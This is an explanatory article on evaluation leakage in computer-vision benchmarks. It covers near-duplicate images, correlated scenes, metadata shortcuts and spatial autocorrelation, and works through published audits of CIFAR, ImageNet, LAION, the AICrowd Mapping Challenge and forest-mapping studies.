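# Evaluation leakage in computer-vision benchmarks: overlapping frames, correlated scenes and metadata shortcuts

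## What an independent test set is and how image data break it

A computer-vision benchmark is a fixed collection of labeled images, with labels such as the species in a photograph or the diagnosis for a scan, and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and to estimate how well a model will do on images it has never seen. The estimate depends on the split, the division of the collection into training, validation and test sets. Developers fit the model on the training set. They use the validation set to compare versions of the model and to make choices such as when to stop training. The test set supplies the final score, which is trustworthy only if the test set played no part in the earlier steps. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, count any data that guided a choice of model as development data, whatever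 the file is called.

The score is meant to estimate the model's risk, which is its average error over all the images it will meet in use. For a trained model f, an image X with true label Y, and a loss L that counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is

R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))],

where E is the average over that whole population of images. Nobody has the whole population, so researchers take the error rate on the test images instead. This works under two conditions. The test images must come from the population of interest, and they must come from it independently of the training images. The second condition matters because f is itself a product of the training images. With independent draws, the test images are as new to f as any others. With dependent draws, they cluster around images that f has already seen, and the average covers an easy neighbourhood of the population.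 Evaluation leakage is any dependence between training and test data that raises or distorts the test score in this way, relative to the new data the score should stand for.

Images in a dataset are seldom independent. Suppose a team films 12 car parks for ten minutes each at 25 frames a second, which gives 180,000 images of 12 scenes. A program then assigns each frame at random to training (80%) or test (20%), which is called a frame-level split. The chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so 96% of test frames have a training image taken 1/25 of a second earlier or later. All 12 car parks also appear in both sets. If the task is to tell whether a bicycle is in view, and one bicycle stood against the fence of car park 7 throughout, a model can get every frame from there right by recognising the fence. Its test score would then be a poor guide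 to how well it would do in a new car park.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and text from the internet, and tested it on 515 surveillance images from 12 video sequences. CLIP chose the right description for 91.8% of the images. The developers did not train it on those sequences for the test, so leakage is not the concern, but 515 overstates the amount of evidence because images from the same sequence are correlated. The standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points if the images were independent, and about 8 if each sequence counted as a single observation.

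### Near-duplicates, correlated scenes and metadata shortcuts

Training and test images can become dependent in three main ways. The most obvious is near-duplication, where two images come from the same shot or differ so little that recognising one amounts to recognising the other. Examples include adjacent video frames and cropped, resized or recompressed copies of one photograph. A model that has memorised the training copy and its label can return that label for the test copy.

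A correlated scene is a place, camera position, subject or recording session that appears in several non-duplicate images. An example is car park 7 photographed again an hour later with different cars in it. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) cites a study of tissue images that put different observations of the same patient into training and test data, although its claim was about new patients. Such a test set includes patients the model was trained on, even if no two of their images look alike.

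The third route is the metadata shortcut, a property of the file or the recording, such as image width, compression or scanner, that predicts the label without the intended visual content. It can occur even when the training and test sets share no photograph or scene. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether such properties can be recovered from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an image. They trained a simple classifier to predict each processing property (compression, sharpening, resizing) and acquisition property (camera model, exposure, aperture) from the embedding. For the best CLIP-type networks, the classifier was more than 80% accurate at identifying which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had undergone. Even with 95% of the picture masked, it identified the camera's manufacturer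 well above chance.

Such a trace becomes a shortcut when it is associated with the label. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this association in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They randomly assigned each class one of 22 JPEG settings, then recompressed a chosen share of the images with their class's setting and the rest with a random one. As that share grew, accuracy rose on test images treated the same way, but it fell on the original test images once the association was strong. The experiment shows that models can use this shortcut, but not how much it contributes to an ordinary ImageNet score. The natural association between JPEG settings and classes in ImageNet is only 0.047, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

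The usual remedy for dependence is a group split, which puts all the images from one group, such as a video, a patient, a camera position or a map area, in either the training data or the test data. If each group is wide enough to hold every copy and every view of a scene, the split stops near-duplicates and correlated scenes from appearing on both sides. It can still leave a metadata shortcut in place. For example, if all the pictures of one class came from a website that compresses heavily and all the pictures of another class came from one that does not, compression will reveal the class even when whole photographers, cities or years are held out. A group split exposes a shortcut only where the link between a property such as compression and the label changes from one group to the next.

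### How much of a score comes from overlap

A simple piece of accounting connects overlap to the headline number. Let q be the share of test items with a counterpart in the training data, a_d the accuracy on those items and a_c the accuracy on the rest. The measured accuracy is then

A = q·a_d + (1 − q)·a_c,

and the difference between the full score and the score on the clean items is A − a_c = q(a_d − a_c). A large overlap therefore matters little if the model does about equally well on both kinds of item, and a small overlap can never move the score by more than q.

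*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* estimates inflation, the part of a test score that would disappear if training and test data were independent, by subtracting accuracy on the clean test images, those with no overlap with the training data, from accuracy on the full test set. The largest estimate across 35 datasets was 0.6 points, on the bird collection Birdsnap, where 12.1% of test images overlapped with the training data. Dividing 0.6 by 0.121 gives an accuracy gap of about 5 points between overlapping and clean images. Country211, a test of identifying the country where a photograph was taken, had the largest overlap, 21.5%, but a difference of only 0.2 points. The text paired with the training copies often did not mention the location, so seeing the picture in training did not supply the answer.

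But q(a_d − a_c) may differ from the actual inflation, because the items with counterparts may be easier or harder to begin with. In CLIP's overlap analysis of the video dataset Kinetics-700, accuracy was 20% lower on the overlapping items because many of them were black frames between shots. The drop doesn't show that seeing test images in training made the model worse.

The causal quantity compares the same items with and without their counterparts in training. Write b_d and b_c for the accuracies on the same two sets of test items after training without the counterparts. Then

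inflation = q(a_d − b_d) + (1 − q)(a_c − b_c).

The second term, which is usually small, is included because extra training images can also change the answers on other test items. The simple difference equals q(a_d − b_d) + q(b_d − a_c), where q(b_d − a_c) is mostly a difference in difficulty.

Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, ran this comparison on photographs of data-centre hardware. They trained a model once with all near-duplicates of the test images withheld, and once with those images put back, which raised q from 0 to 0.37. Human annotators had labelled the test set. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

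| Test images | Near-duplicates withheld from training | Near-duplicates put back |
|---|---|---|
| With a near-duplicate | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| Without one | 62.6 | 62.4 |
| All | 64.3 | 64.3 |

Someone who had only the right-hand column would compute 0.37 × (67.6 − 62.4) and report an inflation of 1.9 points. That estimate is too high because the images with near-duplicates were easier to begin with. The actual change was under 0.1 points.

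Near-duplicates can still inflate scores. When Lobandi and colleagues scored the same models against labels produced by another model, putting the near-duplicates back gained 3.0 points. The training labels came from that same labelling model, so a memorised duplicate reproduced its label, right or wrong. The gain vanished against human labels, probably in part because the labelling model agreed with the annotators on only 66% of the test images, so memorised labels were often wrong. On a benchmark whose training and test copies carry the same label, the effect may well be closer to the 3.0-point gain.

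Retraining is expensive at web scale, but Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP to measure the effect of overlap in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*. They used LAION, a collection of some 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, and tested on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. Accuracy was up to 69% on drawings with a duplicate in LAION and 35% on drawings with nothing similar there. When they trained on a reduced version of LAION with the ImageNet training images added, deleting the 8.3 million images most similar to the test drawings lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%, a far smaller loss than the 34-point gap suggests. Even this 5.4-point drop probably overstates the effect of near-duplicates, since the deletion also removed ordinary drawings of the same objects, which are legitimate training material.

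Comparisons between benchmarks are even weaker evidence of the effect of leakage. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examines tests built on digitised tissue slides and finds that the highest reported accuracies are on two benchmarks where more than 90% of cases overlap with training data. It cautions that such benchmarks may also be easier.

### Independent with respect to which claim

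Whether a test set is independent depends on what the score is for. A company that will run its model on the same 12 cameras for years can test it on later days from those cameras. A buyer in another city needs a test on images from new places. Even a frame-level split is sound if the claim is about new frames from videos already in the training data, though few people need such a claim. Kapoor and Narayanan accordingly count non-independence between training and test samples as leakage unless the claim concerns a population with the same dependence.

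Some claims can be tested only if the same people appear in both the training and test sets. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a well-known archive of time-series data, separates two tasks that need opposite splits. A model meant to recognise a class in new people must be tested on people absent from the training set, while a model meant to re-identify known people must be tested on new recordings of those same people. The same reasoning applies to images. A face-recognition system that opens a door for enrolled staff must be trained on their faces and tested on new photographs of them.

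Repeating an experiment does not correct a wrong choice of independent unit. Ten random frame-level splits of the car-park videos would give very similar scores because they all use the same scenes. Baygin and colleagues make this point about medical recordings, where 600 short segments of brain activity from 30 people still count as 30 independent units for any claim about new people.

Leakage also differs from distribution shift, which is a change in the population between the test and later use. The same scores can reflect either one, depending on the claim. Suppose a model trains on some patients at one hospital, scores 90% on other patients there, and scores 80% at a second hospital with older scanners. If the claim is about new patients at the first hospital, the 90% is valid and the drop to 80% is distribution shift. If the claim is about new hospitals, the 90% is inflated by leakage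 because the training and test data come from the same hospital.

When researchers replace a frame-level split with a split by place, the score usually drops, but leakage may explain only part of the drop. The held-out places may also be darker, or contain rarer objects, than the places in the old test set, and the training set may be less varied because it has lost whole places. To come close to isolating the inflation caused by leakage, a comparison must hold the test images and the amount of training data fixed.

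### Three dimensions of image overlap

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) classifies overlap between training and test images along three dimensions. Modality is whether the training data contain only the test image or also its label. Coverage is whether the overlap is between the training and test parts of one dataset or between two datasets, as when a web-scale training collection includes a benchmark's photographs. Degree is whether the two images are identical (hard leakage) or nearly identical (soft leakage).

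Seeing a test image's label in training can lower a model's score as well as raise it, because a model that memorised the image under one label will get it wrong if the test set gives it another. Overlap within a dataset affects everyone who trains on it, while overlap between datasets distorts comparisons between models by favouring those that happened to train on a web collection containing the test images. The amount of overlap an audit finds depends on how similar two images must be to count as a match. Ramos and colleagues found overlap in all seven datasets they examined. Identical images usually made up less than 3% of a test set, but with near-identical ones included, 10.7% of the test images of OpenImages, a large photograph collection, had a match in LAION. Many of the near-identical pairs show the same person or object in a different pose, so there is no sharp line between soft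 leakage and correlated scenes.

To measure the effect, the researchers compared accuracy on the leaked images, on the remaining images and on a random sample the same size as the leaked set. In a caption-matching test on the Flickr30k dataset, a CLIP-type model trained on LAION ranked the right caption first for 45.6% of the identical leaked photographs and 36.0% of the others. The random sample controls for chance variation in a small sample, but not for the leaked photographs being easier, which is the problem b_d was introduced to solve.

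## CIFAR and ImageNet: near-duplicate photographs

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of 32×32-pixel colour photographs that researchers have used for more than a decade to compare image classifiers. Each contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes, such as bird and truck, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred narrower ones, such as maple tree and lawn mower. Both draw on Tiny Images, a set of about 80 million pictures that its creators collected by entering some 75,000 nouns into image search engines. Popular photographs appear on many websites, often cropped or recoloured, so a collection made this way contains many copies.

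Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for test images with copies or close matches in the training set. A neural network found the most similar training image for each test image, and one annotator compared the pairs by eye. This identified 286 such test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100. The annotator sorted the pairs into three grades. Exact duplicates were identical in almost every pixel. Near-duplicates came from the same camera shot but differed in colour, scale or position. Very similar pairs had different content, but the difference was visible only at a second glance. Most of the pairs were near-duplicates.

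In this audit, 2.9% of CIFAR-10 test images and 8.9% of CIFAR-100 test images have a duplicate in the training set. The rates usually quoted, 3.3% and 10%, also include 39 and 104 duplicates within the test sets. CIFAR-100 may be worse because its classes are narrow. Barz and Denzler suppose that 5,000 different pictures of birds are easier to find than 500 different pictures of maple trees. CIFAR-100 also contains exact duplicates, while CIFAR-10 has none, which suggests that the creators filtered only CIFAR-10 for copies.

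The duplicates were much easier to classify than the other images. ResNet-110, a standard 110-layer classifier, misclassified 2.9% of the duplicated CIFAR-100 images, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set. On CIFAR-10, it misclassified none of the duplicates, compared with 5.3% of the whole test set.

Barz and Denzler then built ciFAIR ("fair CIFAR") by replacing the duplicates in both test sets with new pictures from Tiny Images. They left the training sets unchanged. Across six networks, the error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The abstract reports a 9% to 14% drop in accuracy, but those figures are relative increases in error. For example, ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-100 rose from 26.05% to 29.24%, a relative increase of 12%, while its accuracy fell from 73.95% to 70.76%, a relative decrease of 4%.

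The ranking of the six networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100 and hardly changed on CIFAR-10, where two networks that had been 0.01 percentage points (one test image) apart swapped places. All six could memorise the entire training set, so the duplicates probably helped them by similar amounts. But the comparison covers only networks that had already succeeded. Barz and Denzler suggest that smaller networks, which might generalise just as well but cannot memorise the duplicates, may have gone unpublished because they scored worse on the original test sets.

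### Deleting duplicates and replacing them

The accounting formula for overlap also works with error rates. Let E be the error on the full test set, e_d the error on images with a counterpart in training, and e_c the error on the rest. Then

E = q·e_d + (1 − q)·e_c.

For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, E is 26.05%, q is 0.0891 and e_d is 2.9%, so

e_c = (26.05 − 0.0891 × 2.9) / 0.9109 ≈ 28.3%.

Deleting the duplicates would therefore raise the error by about 2.3 points, to 28.3%, whereas replacing them raised it to 29.24%. The network and nearly all the other images are the same, so the extra 0.9 points must come from the replacements. ResNet-110 must have misclassified about 39% of them, or slightly fewer if Barz and Denzler also replaced the duplicates inside the test set. That error rate is ten points higher than on the original images without a duplicate, and with some 900 replacements, chance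 alone would rarely produce such a gap.

The replacements matter even more on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-110 has an error of 5.26%. Deleting the duplicates would raise this to 5.41%, while replacing them, as ciFAIR-10 does, raises it to 5.77%. Removing duplicates therefore accounts for only about 0.15 points of the 0.51-point rise, and the rest comes from the replacement pictures being harder. ResNet-110 must have misclassified roughly 17 or 18% of them.

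Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, had already found that new pictures from Tiny Images are harder to classify. They assembled a new CIFAR-10 test set of about 2,000 images, matching the original mix of search terms and following the original labelling instructions. A ResNet-110's error still rose from 6.5% to 14.8%. They calculated that near-duplicates in the old test set could explain at most one percentage point of such a gap, and attributed most of it to a small difference between the two sets that they could not identify. The ciFAIR replacements may be difficult partly because Barz and Denzler rejected any candidate that duplicated an existing image. Barz and Denzler also had no published labelling instructions for CIFAR-100.

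Neither 28.3% nor 29.24% is the error ResNet-110 would have on the original test images if it were retrained without their duplicates in the training set. If the duplicated test images were then as hard as the others, the inflation would be 2.3 points. If the network got only 15% of them wrong, the inflation would be 1.1 points. The lower figure is plausible because the duplicated images may be easier than average. Cockroach, orange, lawn mower and apple have some of the highest duplicate counts, and photographs of these subjects often show a single object against a plain background.

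Geier (2019), in *Training on Test Data*, applied the method of Barz and Denzler to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing from an online shop, and deleted the matches without replacing them. This removed 5.98% of the test images and lowered the accuracy of four simple classifiers, including a decision tree and a random forest, by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. Matched pairs could differ by one feature, such as a button or a zip, so many may show different garments of the same type.

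### What counts as a match

Published duplicate rates for CIFAR-10 range from 3.3% (Barz and Denzler) to 10%, although the images are the same in every audit. Recht and colleagues found about 800 matches, or 8% of the test set, by inspecting the ten nearest training images under each of two similarity measures. They counted a pair if both images showed the same object in the same pose, allowing for changes in zoom, colour, stretch and position but not rotation.

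Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) report the highest figure, in *Datamodels*. They trained hundreds of thousands of networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 to estimate how much each training image affects the prediction for each test image. For each test image, they showed nine crowd workers the ten training images with the largest positive effect and asked which clearly came from the same scene. For roughly 10% of the test images, more than half of the workers picked at least one training image. A same-scene criterion covers correlated scenes as well as near-duplicates, so it should give a higher count.

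The definitions explain only part of the spread. Barz and Denzler checked one neighbour per test image and stopped after 20 consecutive pairs that did not match, while the other two groups checked ten or more candidates for every image. Some of the difference between 3.3% and 8% may therefore come from duplicates that Barz and Denzler never checked.

For CIFAR-10, the definition of a match affects the corrected score less than it affects the number of matches. If ResNet-110 made no errors on matched images, its error on the remaining images would be 5.4% with Barz and Denzler's 286 matches, and 5.8% if a tenth of the test set had a match. The difference is small because the network classifies about 95% of the images correctly. CIFAR-100 scores could be inflated more because error rates are higher on that dataset.

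### Identical photographs with conflicting labels

In ImageNet, exact duplicates lower the score. The official test labels are not public, so researchers usually report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports that 797 of these, or 1.6%, also appear pixel for pixel in the training set, each with a different label.

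ImageNet's creators gathered candidate photographs separately for each class and asked crowd workers only whether the named object was present, without offering other classes. The same photograph could therefore be accepted under two labels, especially if it showed two objects or one of two similar dog breeds. The creators then appear to have removed duplicates within each class but not between classes, which would explain why the remaining duplicates have conflicting labels.

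In many of these conflicts, both labels are correct. Vasudevan and colleagues had lists of all acceptable labels for part of the validation set, which let them check 331 training labels. Of these, 219 (66%) were also acceptable for the photograph. Ordinary ImageNet scoring accepts only one label, so a model that has memorised the training label gets no credit for it.

Ramos and colleagues found nearly the same set of images with an automatic search. They matched 789 validation images to an identical training image, and 98.6% of the pairs had different labels. ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, scored 80.37% on the full validation set but only 30.16% on these images. The results for near-identical images look quite different, but the published table hides this because its "soft" rows include the identical images as well. The difference between the rows gives the following breakdown:

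| Closest match in ImageNet training set | Label in training | Validation images | ResNet50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Same | 11 | 100% |
| Identical | Different | 778 | 29% |
| Near-identical | Same | 801 | 96% |
| Near-identical | Different | 90 | 47% |

Nine in ten near-identical pairs share a label, and accuracy on those pairs is far above average. The number of images with no match of either kind should be 48,320 (50,000 minus the 1,680 matched images), not the 36,720 given in the table. The published accuracies combine to the overall score only with 48,320.

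Photographs with two plausible labels are hard to score well on even without training copies, so the low accuracy on identical images does not alone show how much harm the copies do. To measure that harm, Vasudevan and colleagues deleted the duplicates from the training set and retrained a ResNet50 from scratch. Accuracy on the 797 validation images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, so the copies had caused some of the errors, but the network still got most of these images wrong. Overall accuracy stayed at 76.0%.

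Dropping the 797 images from the validation set would raise ResNet50's accuracy from 76.0% to about 76.8%. Leakage accounts for only about 0.2 points of that gain, or 0.016 × (40.2 − 26.9). The other 0.6 points reflect how hard the images are to score. Leakage had a smaller effect on a much larger model that Vasudevan and colleagues had first trained on another image collection. Its accuracy on the 797 images rose only from 42.5% to 45.1%.

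In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) removed the same 797 images from the validation set and rescored two models. EfficientNetV2, which learned from ImageNet's training labels, improved from 85.56% to 86.51%. OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP that classifies by matching images to class names, improved from 84.61% to 85.27%. OpenCLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labels, so conflicting labels in the ImageNet training set cannot explain its gain. By the accounting formula, EfficientNetV2 got about 27% of the removed images right and OpenCLIP about 44%. These figures are close to ResNet50's accuracy before and after the copies were deleted, respectively.

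In the same audit, Kisel and colleagues identified 269 validation images with a near-duplicate in the training set, but removing them changed each model's accuracy by no more than 0.03 points. They also report that 34 of the 50 validation images in the class "planetarium" show one building in Buenos Aires, which appears many times in the training set too. A model can do well on this class by recognising that building, and a search for copies would largely miss this kind of correlated scene.

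Leakage between ImageNet's training and validation sets therefore has two opposing effects. The identical images lower a ResNet50's score by about 0.2 points. The 801 near-identical images with matching labels may raise it by a similar amount, since they make up 1.6% of the validation set and the model scores about 15 points higher on them than on the rest. That estimate assumes they would otherwise be of average difficulty. Because the two effects could roughly cancel, a researcher who looked only at the overall score could miss both.

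### ImageNet photographs in LAION

Ramos and colleagues also searched LAION for images from five benchmarks. They found identical or near-identical matches for 10.7% of the images in OpenImages, 9.6% in TextCaps (photographs containing text), 4.6% in both ImageNet and the object-recognition set COCO, and 1.8% in Flickr30k. Identical images made up about 3 percentage points of the OpenImages and TextCaps figures.

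They then tested an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION, a much weaker one than the model Kisel and colleagues used, on different parts of the ImageNet validation set:

| Validation images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.18% |
| Identical image in LAION | 271 | 60.15% |
| No identical image in LAION | 49,729 | 54.15% |
| Random sample | 271 | 53.51% |
| Identical or near-identical image in LAION | 2,281 | 67.65% |
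| Neither | 47,719 | 53.54% |
| Random sample | 2,281 | 54.84% |

The original table mistakenly repeats the number of matched images, 2,281, as the number with no match of either kind. The correct number is 47,719, which again agrees with the published accuracies, so the error does not affect the result.

Accuracy was 14 points higher on the matched images than on the rest. Ramos and colleagues take this as strong evidence that having them in the training data improved the model's performance. But the matched images are a small part of the validation set, so leaving them out lowers the overall score by only 0.64 points.

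### Whether leaked images are simply easier

Photographs that appear on many websites tend to be clear pictures of common things, and a web-trained model has seen many similar pictures. It would probably do better than average on such photographs even if its training data contained no copies of them. The random samples in the table do not control for this.

OpenCLIP's scores in the table suggest that difficulty is a large part of the explanation. It scored about 69% on the 2,010 near-identical images left after removing the identical ones from the larger group, but only 60% on the identical images. If memorising the test photograph were the main cause, identical copies should help at least as much as near-identical ones. The identical group is small, but a gap of this size is unlikely to be chance. The Flickr30k caption results suggest the opposite, because identical photographs had a clear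 advantage there. In the larger group, which also allowed near-identical matches, the right caption ranked first for 34.9% of images, against 33.1% for the rest, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated samples.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* checked 35 datasets for overlap. Nine had no detected overlap, and the median overlap was 2.2%. On individual datasets, accuracy on the overlapping images differed from accuracy on the clean ones by up to 20 points in either direction, but overall accuracy changed by more than 0.1 points on only seven datasets. Only two of those seven changes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

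Like the comparison on LAION, this analysis assumes that the overlapping images come from the same distribution as the rest of the test set. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises that assumption. The CLIP developers had already acknowledged the problem, noting that differences in difficulty could either hide or imitate an effect of leakage. They also could not check how many matches their detector had missed among 400 million training images. On CIFAR-100, where the images are tiny, the detector falsely matched different birds or aeroplanes. Both kinds of error make the overlapping and clean groups more alike, so leakage looks less important.

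Even so, the results of the CLIP analysis and the LAION study differ less than their conclusions do. The largest change the CLIP developers found was 0.6 points, and the change on ImageNet in the LAION study was 0.64. Ramos and colleagues stress the large gap on the leaked images, while the CLIP developers stress the small change in the overall score.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also ran their retraining experiment for the ImageNet validation set, and the result supports the smaller estimate. They deleted the 377,340 images that were closer to a validation image than any ImageNet training image was, and accuracy fell only from 68.66% to 68.62%. Because the ImageNet training set was in both runs, the experiment could not remove every close match. By their count, 2.67% of validation images have a near-duplicate in ImageNet's own training set and only 0.14% have one in LAION. The LAION figure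 is about a thirtieth of the one Ramos and colleagues found, so the two groups clearly used very different cut-offs.

An effect of half a point would barely change estimates of how well these models classify photographs, but it could change the order of two models half a point apart if only one had trained on the leaked images. On CIFAR, all the networks are trained on the same 50,000 images, so the duplicates distort the error rate much more than the ranking.

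## AICrowd and Functional Map of the World: repeated satellite images and places

In the AICrowd Mapping Challenge, a benchmark for outlining buildings in satellite images, more than nine-tenths of the test images have a copy in the training set, compared with at most about a tenth on CIFAR and ImageNet. Its images are 300×300-pixel tiles at 30 cm of ground per pixel, with polygons tracing the buildings. The benchmark has 280,741 tiles for training, 60,317 for validation and 60,697 for testing. Its creators derived them from SpaceNet 2, an older collection covering Las Vegas, Paris, Shanghai and Khartoum. They supplied the polygons in a format that most vision software can read, which helped make the benchmark popular.

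Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou computed a short fingerprint of every tile and looked for identical fingerprints (*Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets*, 2023; CVPR 2026). They found 56,368 of the validation tiles (93.45%) and 56,608 of the test tiles (93.26%) in the training set.

The training set also contains duplicates. Counting rotated and mirrored copies as duplicates, only 29,338 of its tiles are distinct, and the validation set has 14,166 distinct tiles. After removing the duplicates, Adimoolam and colleagues deleted every training tile that matched a validation tile. This removed 13,946 distinct tiles, nearly as many as the deduplicated validation set contains, and left 15,392, or 5.5% of the original training set.

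The same search matched only about 1% of the tiles in SpaceNet 2, the source of AICrowd's images, and the inspected matches were blank areas with no data. AICrowd's creators therefore almost certainly introduced the duplicates when they assembled the dataset.

### Scores on seen and unseen tiles

HiSup is a neural network that outlines buildings, and its developers reported results on AICrowd. Adimoolam and colleagues split the test set into tiles with an exact copy in the training set and tiles with no overlap, then tested the published model on each group. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the predicted outlines match the annotated ones more closely. HiSup scored 79.7 on the duplicated tiles, 65.4 on the tiles with no overlap and 79.4 on the full test set.

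The seen tiles make up nearly the whole test set, so the overall score is 14 points above the score on new tiles. There are at most about 4,100 unseen tiles, and they could be harder than the rest, which may explain some of the gap. Adimoolam and colleagues did not retrain HiSup without the copies, which would have shown how much of the gap was due to difficulty.

Validation tiles with wrong or incomplete annotations provide a second kind of evidence. HiSup and another network, PolyWorld, reproduced the mistakes. A model that had learned what buildings look like should outline a plainly visible house even if the annotator missed it. The image gives the model no reason to leave the house out, but the annotation of the training copy does. Easier test tiles could raise a score but could not make a model repeat an arbitrary mistake.

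The evidence of memorisation is weaker for mistakes that follow a rule. If annotators always skipped small sheds, a model could learn to skip them without memorising any tile. Adimoolam and colleagues also show examples but do not count how often the networks copied an error. Still, every copied error raises the score, because the test annotation contains the same error.

### How copies reach both sides of a split

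Satellite images are too large for most networks, so developers cut them into tiles. Networks tend to do worse near the edge of a tile, so developers commonly let neighbouring tiles overlap, according to an entry on Encyclopedia.pub. If each tile starts half a tile's width after the last one, both across and down, it shares half its area with each of four neighbours. If a program then puts 80% of the tiles in training at random, the chance that all four neighbours of a test tile are also in the test set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so nearly every test tile would have at least half of its area in the training set.

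Augmentation can also put versions of the same image in both the training and test sets. Developers often add rotated or mirrored versions of their images so that a network trains on more varied images. This is harmless if they do it after the split and keep the new versions in the training set. But if a developer stores four versions of each tile and then assigns the files at random, 80% to training, a test file has a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.2³) of having at least one other version of itself in training.

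Adimoolam and colleagues do not explain how AICrowd's copies arose. The rotated and mirrored ones suggest augmentation before the split, and the counts of exact copies fit random assignment. The training, validation and test sets hold 70%, 15% and 15% of the files. If every tile existed as m identical files and a program scattered them at random, then

share of test files with a copy in training = 1 − 0.3^(m−1),

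share of training files with a copy in validation = 1 − 0.85^(m−1).

Three files per tile would give 91% and 28%, and four would give 97% and 39%. The audit's figures, 93% and 34%, fall between these. The fit is worse if rotated and mirrored versions count as copies. There are then about 13 files per distinct tile, and random assignment should have put nearly nine-tenths of the distinct tiles in the validation set, but the audit found only about half there. Perhaps some tiles had far more copies than others.

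### Different images of one place

Removing duplicate images from a dataset can still leave different images of the same place. Functional Map of the World is a benchmark for recognising what a site is used for, such as a port or an arena, from a satellite image. The dataset includes the coordinates of each image, so researchers can measure the geographic distance between test and training images without comparing the images by eye.

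Ilyas and colleagues measured the distances between test and training images in a version with 21,404 training images and 3,138 test images. About 20% of the test images were within 0.25 miles (400 m) of a training image, and about 80% were within 2.6 miles (4.2 km), even though the dataset had already been de-duplicated. As with CIFAR-10, the amount of leakage depends on the cut-off. Two images 400 m apart may well show the same port with different ships, while two 4 km apart may share only a town and a style of building.

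For each test image, Ilyas and colleagues also ranked the training images by estimated effect, as they had on CIFAR-10. Training images of nearby places appeared in the top ten more often than when images were ranked by similarity in a standard embedding. This suggests that networks use other pictures of a place, but the researchers did not measure how this affects accuracy. It could even lower accuracy, because an arena and the school next door have different labels, and a model that recognises the neighbourhood may give the wrong one.

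### Spatial autocorrelation

Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby things to be more alike than distant ones. Suppose there are eight forest plots in a row. The trees in the first four are 12, 13, 12 and 13 m tall, and those in the last four, an older stand, are 24, 25, 24 and 25 m tall. Someone who hides plot 3 and guesses its height from its neighbours will guess 13 m and be wrong by 1 m. Someone who hides the whole older stand and guesses from the nearest remaining plot will also guess 13 m, but be wrong by 11 or 12 m. Both tests use the same method, which requires no knowledge of what makes trees tall.

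Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Spatially autocorrelated training and validation samples inflate performance assessment*, measured the effect on a network that labels tree species in drone photographs. They cut photographs of 47 sites in Germany's Black Forest, each 100 m square, into about 1,500 adjacent, non-overlapping tiles per site. They trained the network on 80% of the tiles from 10, 25 or 40 sites, then tested it on the remaining tiles from those sites and on tiles from seven other sites. Scores were 27.9%, 17.7% and 14.6% higher, respectively, on the training sites. Each tile was only 2.56 m across, so neighbouring tiles could show the same tree.

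This comparison is better controlled than most because the researchers ran the same trained network on both tests. They also drew the seven sites at random five times, so the unfamiliar sites should have been about as hard as the familiar ones on average. Flipping the training tiles and changing their colours did not shrink the gap.

A model can also exploit location without any two images looking alike. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, used satellite measurements, climate and terrain to predict the weight of living forest per hectare across central Africa. Their data came from more than 190,000 field plots, combined into about 60,000 squares of 1 km. They tested the model by cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and holds out each part in turn for testing while training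 on the rest. With randomly chosen parts, the model explained 53% of the variation in forest weight (R² = 0.53). With 44 geographical clusters as the parts, it explained 14%. When they excluded all training squares within 100 km of a test square, it explained almost none of the variation.

A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well at every distance. Ploton and colleagues also found that the satellite and environmental variables could be used to predict a square's position to within about 25 km. The variables had mainly served to identify each square's location, and the model's predictions were based on what the forest was like nearby. These two results are stronger evidence than the drop in R², which could have occurred because distant forests are harder to predict.

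### Hyperspectral images split pixel by pixel

A hyperspectral image records tens or hundreds of narrow bands of light at each pixel, which helps distinguish materials that look the same to the eye. Labelling is laborious, so researchers usually train and test on a single image, randomly assigning its labelled pixels to the training or test set. To classify a pixel, a network typically takes in a patch containing that pixel and those around it.

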